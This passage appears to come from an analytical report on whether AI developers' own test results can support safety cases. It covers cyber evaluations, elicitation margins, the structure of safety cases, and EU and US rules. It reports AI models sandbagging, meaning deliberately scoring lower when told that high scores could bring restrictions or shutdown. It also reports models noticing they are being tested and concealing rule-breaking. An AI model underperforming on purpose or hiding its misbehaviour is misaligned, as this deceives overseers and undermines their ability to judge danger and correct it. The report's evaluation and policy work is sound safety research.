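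AISI's figures were soon out of date. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. The first version had never completed Cooling Tower. AISI had already cut its estimate of the doubling time for models' cyber abilities from eight months to 4.7, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend.

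By July, some publicly released models were doing as well as the newer Mythos. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions that the best released models finished The Last Ones in six and seven of ten attempts. The score of seven matches the result for Sol in OpenAI's system card, so in this case OpenAI seems to have reported an outsider's result accurately.

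Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. In April, Anthropic had treated this ability as a reason to withhold a model. Three months later, the same ability was beginning to appear, less reliably, in a model that Moonshot planned to let anyone download.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

Launch claims can also mislead people about danger. The scores DeepSeek published for its V4 Pro model in April 2026 put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested the model itself and found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's own scores show where the difference lies:

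| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32%, estimated from some of the tasks | 46% | 71% |

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, so there is no sign that the company reported false numbers. The two comparisons differ because they use different tests. DeepSeek was close to the American models in science and mathematics but well behind on the tests in the last three rows, none of which appeared in its launch report.

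CAISI combines the results into a rating for each model. A 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's rating was 800, Opus 4.6's was 999 and GPT-5.5's was 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in showing that American models are ahead. But it chose its tests before seeing the results and gave all the models the same harness and budget, which leaves less room for bias. Its choice of tests still affects the eight-month figure, just as DeepSeek's choice affected the two-month figure.

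A model's general ability can be a poor guide to its ability in one dangerous field, so a cybersecurity score is more useful than a general one for judging danger. CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it roughly level overall with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had launched in December 2025. In cybersecurity, it was about as capable as Opus 4.6, which came out two months later than GPT-5.2.

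### Models that notice they are being tested

All these tests depend on a model doing its best, or behaving as it normally would, while someone is testing it. It may not do so if it recognises the test. For its April 2026 *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta looked for signs of this by having a language model read the written reasoning of its Muse Spark model. In 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal tests, Muse Spark wrote that it might be in a test.

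Those figures come from the report's summary. The detailed section gives 17.6% and 1.0%, which are close to the plain averages for the six public and three internal tests in Meta's table. Those averages give a test with 100 samples the same weight as one with 9,131, whereas pooling all the samples gives 9.9% and 1.2%. Whichever figures are right, Muse Spark showed suspicion much more often on the public tests. Meta suggests that its training data may have included information about those tests, or that the internal tests looked more realistic.

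Meta then compared the samples in which the model was suspicious with the rest. It found a significant difference on three tests, and the model did better when suspicious on all three. On AbstentionBench, which checks whether a model admits that it can't know an answer, Muse Spark was right in 82% of suspicious samples and 57% of the others. Only 100 of the 1,178 samples were suspicious, so the difference would have raised the overall score by only about 2 points. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because questions that look like tricks may also be easier to handle correctly.

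On tests of dangerous knowledge in chemistry and biology, Muse Spark's output expressed suspicion of being tested in at most 2.1% of samples. Meta concluded that test awareness had not affected its decision to launch the model. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. When Meta asked Muse Spark directly whether it was looking at a safety test, the model correctly identified about 43% of the safety tests.

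The most serious threat to a claim of low danger is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide an ability. When Meta told Muse Spark that showing too much dangerous knowledge could lead to restrictions or a shutdown, the model's scores fell by about 4% on average, with a significant drop on two of six sets of questions. Apollo Research tested the same model and found underperformance of 32% when it spelled out how the results would affect deployment. Apollo found a larger problem than Meta did, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the setups and measures differ.

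This probably did not change Meta's biology and chemistry rating, because Meta had already judged the model likely to be high-risk in those areas before safeguards. Hidden ability would matter more in cybersecurity, where Meta rated the risk as moderate or lower, but Meta's sandbagging tests covered only chemistry and biology.

Results for GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to interpret. Apollo Research found that Sol voiced awareness of being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautions that a lower rate could mean the model notices fewer tests or mentions them less often. OpenAI measured a broader category, any reasoning about how the model would be graded or monitored, and found slightly more of it in Sol than in GPT-5.5. In Apollo's sandbagging test, Sol's accuracy did not drop when it had an incentive to answer wrongly.

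METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had found and disclosed cases in which the model broke rules and concealed what it had done, so METR thought the company would probably also notice more serious problems. METR could become more worried if a future model misbehaved far less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says outside testing before release can't determine whether such a model has actually improved or is hiding its misbehaviour, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

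As a partial remedy, OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model and has the new model write the next reply, so the setting looks like ordinary use. Sol almost never reasoned about being graded or monitored in these replays. The replays work well for estimating how a model will behave with ordinary users, but they reveal little about the most dangerous things it could do, because ordinary users rarely ask for those things.

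## How much weight can a safety case put on a developer's own results?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced the method for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers also use it for railways and aircraft. A developer that cites test results to explain why its model is safe to release is making the same kind of argument, even if it calls the document a system card or a risk report.

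### The parts of a safety case

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to advanced AI in six steps:

1. The developer describes the whole system it wants to deploy, and the setting.
2. It lists the outcomes that would be unacceptable, such as terrorists using the system to develop a biological weapon.
3. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model.
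4. It divides the system into smaller parts, such as an agent together with the software that monitors it.
5. It argues that no part is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. It argues the same for the parts acting together.

The conclusion is that the chance of a catastrophe over a fixed period is below some limit, for which Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example. They describe four kinds of argument that a developer can use in the last two steps:

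- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions.
- Control: the system could not cause one with the existing safeguards in place.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause one, but reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- Deference: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the system to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with inability arguments and move down this list as models improved, because a model that can do much of the work people do will probably have some dangerous abilities too. OpenAI has already moved partway down the list, since it rates GPT-5.6 Sol as High in biology and cybersecurity and depends on safeguards in those areas. For AI self-improvement, it still relies on an inability argument, which is that Sol is below High.

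### Where a test score enters the argument

The UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, helped to write a detailed template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, start from a broad claim and replace it with narrower ones until a test can settle the last:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
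2. It can't raise a particular kind of attacker to a higher level of skill. In their example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
3. It can't bring that person up to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice on proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the real attack. The template uses practice puzzles in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system.
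4. It scored below the apprentice's level on those puzzles in a particular test.

The developer's result supports only the fourth claim. To support the first, the developer also has to show that the puzzles predict success in real attacks, that the pass mark is in the right place, that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and that nobody has overlooked an easier way to do harm. If each of these four supporting claims is 90% likely to be true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only 66%, even if the score is perfectly accurate.

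Goemans and colleagues ask developers to list objections that could undermine a step in the argument. One objection they raise is that evaluators may choose tasks the system does badly on, perhaps because of commercial pressure to release it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) outlines a similar argument based on capability "red lines", and warns that such a case might not be sound even for near-term systems.

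The hardest claim to establish is that the testers drew out the model's full ability. One success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers used a poor prompt or harness. Clymer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning as a check. People do the proxy tasks, the developer trains the model on their solutions, and the model tries again. If it still fails, that is strong evidence that it can't do the tasks, at least by the methods it was shown. Attackers may still get more out of the model, since a government, for example, could train it on a private collection of software flaws.

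### The direction of the error

A developer benefits from a high score at launch but from a low one in an inability argument, because a score above the danger line means extra safeguards, a delay or no release. A record of overstating scores at launch therefore doesn't by itself predict that a developer will understate dangerous capabilities, which is the error that matters for safety. Developers' scores on well-known question-and-answer tests are probably 1 to 3 points too high. If their scores on dangerous tasks were too high by the same amount, their inability arguments would be slightly too cautious.

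The errors that matter for safety are those that make a score too low:

| Source of error | Effect on the score | Effect on an inability argument |
|---|---|---|
| Test answers in the training data | Too high | Too cautious |
| Publishing the best of several runs | Too high | Too cautious |
| Marking that accepts incomplete answers | Too high | Too cautious |
| Marking that rejects correct answers | Too low | Too confident |
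| A harness that discards the model's reasoning | Too low | Too confident |
| Safeguards that make the model refuse | Too low | Too confident |
| A model that fails on purpose | Too low | Too confident |

Some of these errors already occur in safety reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers have sometimes reported results only for models with safeguards switched on. Such results understate how dangerous a model would be if users got around the safeguards. Even a good change to a test can lower the score. For o3, OpenAI made a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols open-ended so that it would be harder and more realistic. Models can no longer gain points by guessing, so a danger threshold set for the old version would be too high for the new one.

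Faulty tasks can have the same effect. After auditing SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI warned that flawed tests can give a false picture of what models can do, "misrepresenting safety cases and affecting research priorities". On the older SWE-bench Verified, flawed tasks may have capped scores at about 84% for models without inside knowledge of the tasks. If a developer had set the danger threshold at 85%, every such model would have passed as safe.

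McCaslin and colleagues also describe how Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. This is a closer precedent for a dishonest safety case than an inflated launch score is, because Volkswagen, like a developer making a safety case, needed a low result. METR found nothing so deliberate in its reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI. The closest thing was Anthropic's decision to follow up only with the employees whose survey answers were worrying.

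Control arguments, by contrast, need high scores for the safeguards. If a developer reports that its monitoring software catches 99% of attacks and the true figure is 95%, five times as many attacks get through as the safety case assumes. A habit of overstating results would be dangerous here, so the record of launch claims becomes more relevant to safety as developers come to depend on safeguards.

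### Reasons to trust a low score

Developers often use the same scores for marketing and for safety. OpenAI says the evaluations it tracks inform its decisions about deployment and safety. It also advertised GPT-6 Astra's 39% on ExploitBench, so it would find it hard to tell a regulator that Astra is bad at exploiting software flaws. Advertising a score makes it harder to understate that capability in a safety case, but only if both use the same test. By contrast, OpenAI's case that Sol is below High in self-improvement depends on its own internal tests. A launch table can also understate the performance of an older product or a rival's, as OpenAI's table for Astra did with Sol's ExploitBench score.

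Developers also sometimes assume that a model is dangerous without waiting for proof. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A developer that does this gains nothing from a low score. But this precaution is easiest to take when the developer can still sell the model with the added safeguards. A developer has a much stronger reason to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability when it would otherwise have to stop the release, which is also when a mistake would do the most harm.

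The best of these counter-arguments is that being publicly proved wrong hurts a developer. Once a model is on sale, anyone with a better harness can disprove its developer's claim that it lacks an ability, and one clear success is enough. This probably deters deliberate understatement but not honest mistakes, because a developer that has failed to draw out an ability doesn't know the model has it. The proof also comes after release, which is too late for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

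There is little direct evidence on whether developers' safety scores tend to be too high or too low. On virology questions, OpenAI's score for Sol was 2 points above SecureBio's, so OpenAI did not understate Sol's ability. But OpenAI had already rated Sol as High in biology and had nothing to gain from a low score.

Accidental errors are probably a bigger problem than dishonesty. ARC Prize had no reason to make OpenAI's models look weak, and its harness still produced scores far below what the models could do. A developer's safety team could make a similar mistake, and would have less reason to look for it if it hoped for a low score.

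### How large should the margin be?

Clymer and colleagues use 50% accuracy on a set of questions about biological weapons as an example of a danger line. Suppose a developer adopts a line of 50% on some test of 200 tasks and its model scores 38%. The model is 12 points below the line, and the argument survives some errors but not others:

| Possible error | Size (points) | Corrected score | Below the line? |
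|---|---|---|---|
| The average gap in SPAR's study, but in the dangerous direction | 5 | 43% | Yes |
| Sampling error (two standard errors) | 7 | 45% | Yes |
| A better harness | 25 | 63% | No |

The last row uses the 25-point rise that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games after it changed two settings. That test's scoring squares a model's efficiency, so a 25-point rise on it is not equivalent to one on a pass-or-fail test. But MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between two programming interfaces, and a rise of that size would also put the model above the threshold.

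The average error is the wrong guide because it hides the rare large ones. In a set of ten safety cases, nine might have scores that are 2 points too low and one a score that is 25 points too low, for an average error of 4.3 points. A developer that allowed for 5 points of error would have enough margin in nine cases, but in the tenth it could release a model that was nearly 20 points over the safety threshold while believing it was just below. An average is useful to a buyer who makes many small purchases and can absorb a bad one, but it is much less useful when one mistake could be catastrophic.

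The margin should therefore match the largest plausible elicitation error. The argument holds if

measured score + sampling error + largest plausible elicitation error + expected improvement during use < danger line.

With an elicitation error of 25 points and a 200-task test, the model in the example would have to score about 19% or less for the safety case to rely on inability alone, before any allowance for later improvement. At 38%, the developer also needs safeguards.

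An allowance of a few points may be enough for multiple-choice science questions, where outsiders and developers usually agree closely, but the record supports 25 points or more for long tasks with tools. A developer can also measure how much its own model's score changes when it tries several harnesses, raises the computing budget and fine-tunes the model. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, as it was when the UK institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, the developer doesn't know the model's limit, and the score is weak support for an inability argument.

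Clymer and colleagues suggest expressing the margin as a difference in difficulty. The developer tests easier versions of the dangerous task, and if the model fails even those, it is probably far from being able to do the dangerous task itself. This helps when every model scores zero on a test, because a zero doesn't show how close a model is to its first success. But the method needs a reliable scale of difficulty. METR's estimates of how long a task Sol could complete ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, so Sol could be above or below a danger threshold set at 100 hours.

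A margin that wide would rule out inability arguments for many capable models, including some harmless ones, and the safeguards used instead would get in the way of legitimate users. Goemans and colleagues say that how much risk is acceptable depends partly on a system's benefits, which a safety case does not weigh. For most tests, a developer can reduce the margin it needs by testing more thoroughly, and it should have to show that work before it claims a smaller margin.

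### What each remedy can fix

The usual proposals for better evidence deal with different errors:

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Full reporting of settings | Readers can't tell how hard the testers tried | The test itself may be bad, or the report inaccurate |
| Outside re-runs | Slips, false numbers and lucky runs | A fault in the shared harness or the questions |
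| Deeper access for outsiders | Weak elicitation, refusals and some hidden abilities | A poor choice of tasks |
| Evaluators the developer doesn't pay | Pressure over tasks, wording and conclusions | Lack of skill or access |

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, is the most developed version of full reporting. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. For example, a report should specify the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the elicitation methods. It should also explain which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether the developer decided this in advance. This last disclosure is especially valuable because a developer that sets its danger threshold after seeing the score can always set it just above that score.

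McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM assesses how well tests are reported, not how good the tests are. A developer could meet every criterion while fully describing a weak test harness, but readers could then notice the weakness and allow a wider margin for error.

A re-run is less useful for a safety case than for a launch claim. It can expose a false number, but if the developer's harness discards the model's reasoning, an outsider who uses the same harness will get the same low score. Outsiders need to try to beat the developer's result, which requires a version of the model that doesn't refuse, permission to fine-tune it, access to its private reasoning and advice from the people who built it. Of the four remedies, deeper access helps an inability argument most because it addresses the error most likely to invalidate one, which is underestimating what the model can do.

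Independent funding helps with the choice of tasks and the wording of conclusions, where a developer's influence is hard for outsiders to see. To deal with incentives more directly, Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators review a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Whoever writes the risk case succeeds by getting a high score from the model, which balances the developer's interest in a low one.

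### Cost, secrecy and weaker testers

Thorough testing is expensive. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each, and a safety case may need many tests with several harnesses. These sums are small compared with the cost of training a leading model, so they are a bigger obstacle for small developers and for the non-profits that do much of the checking. For large companies, time is a bigger problem than cost, since outside testers often get only a few weeks before a launch.

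A better objection is that a full account of a biological weapons test could help someone build such a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from it in the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with such bodies. Readers then have to trust the independent body, but that is better than having only the developer's word.

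Outsiders also tend to be worse at elicitation than the company that trained the model. A weak outside test makes an honest developer look dishonest in a dispute about a launch, but it makes a dangerous model look safe when the safety case argues that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If a developer measures 38% and an outsider gets 30%, the outsider has not confirmed that the model is below the safety case's threshold, since both may have missed the same ability. The safety case should use the highest credible score from anyone rather than the average. Luck can push the highest of several scores up a little, but that error makes the safety case more cautious.

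### What the EU requires

European Union law requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The EU's AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order changes, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

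Developers can comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, and the European Commission then focuses on checking that signatories follow it. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires something close to a safety case. Before release, a developer must send the AI Office a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, along with the conditions under which that justification would fail.

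The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, later improvements in ability and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This is very close to the margin derived above, but the Code gives no numbers and requires only that the margin be "appropriate". A developer could allow 5 points for a long agentic task and argue that it had complied.

The Code's rules on elicitation require testers to match what a relevant attacker could get out of the model, and to use tools and harnesses equivalent to those in the products the developer expects. A safety test that discarded the model's reasoning would break the second requirement if the developer's product kept it. Testing teams should also get enough computing power, engineering help to fix bugs and refusals that lower scores, and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that 20 working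 days is enough for most tests.

Outside evaluators must also take part, and they can't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. The definition doesn't settle whether a fee for the evaluation counts as financial dependence. The requirement is still firmer than those developers have set themselves. Anthropic's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for staff to include outside findings "when available".

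The rule on outside evaluators has two exceptions. One applies when a developer has searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then account for the extra uncertainty. The other applies when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has already passed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.

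This second exception makes overstated scores dangerous again. Suppose the old model's true ability is 30%, but it scored 35% because some answers were in its training data. A new model with an accurate score of 34% would look slightly weaker even though it is 4 points stronger, and its developer could avoid an outside evaluation. The Code calls for developers to allow for measurement errors in this comparison, again without specifying how much.

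### What the US requires

American federal testing is voluntary and largely secret. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers give security agencies early access to a model for up to 30 days. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. According to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026), the White House finalised its framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date.

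In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, so it may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. Without the document, outsiders can't tell how hard the government's testers try to draw out a model's abilities or whether they leave any margin for error.

California has gone further with a 2025 law, SB 53, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law leaves companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies can verify the companies' claims. They think California still needs to strengthen the organisations that would do the testing. Until it does, the state will depend heavily on the developers' own results.
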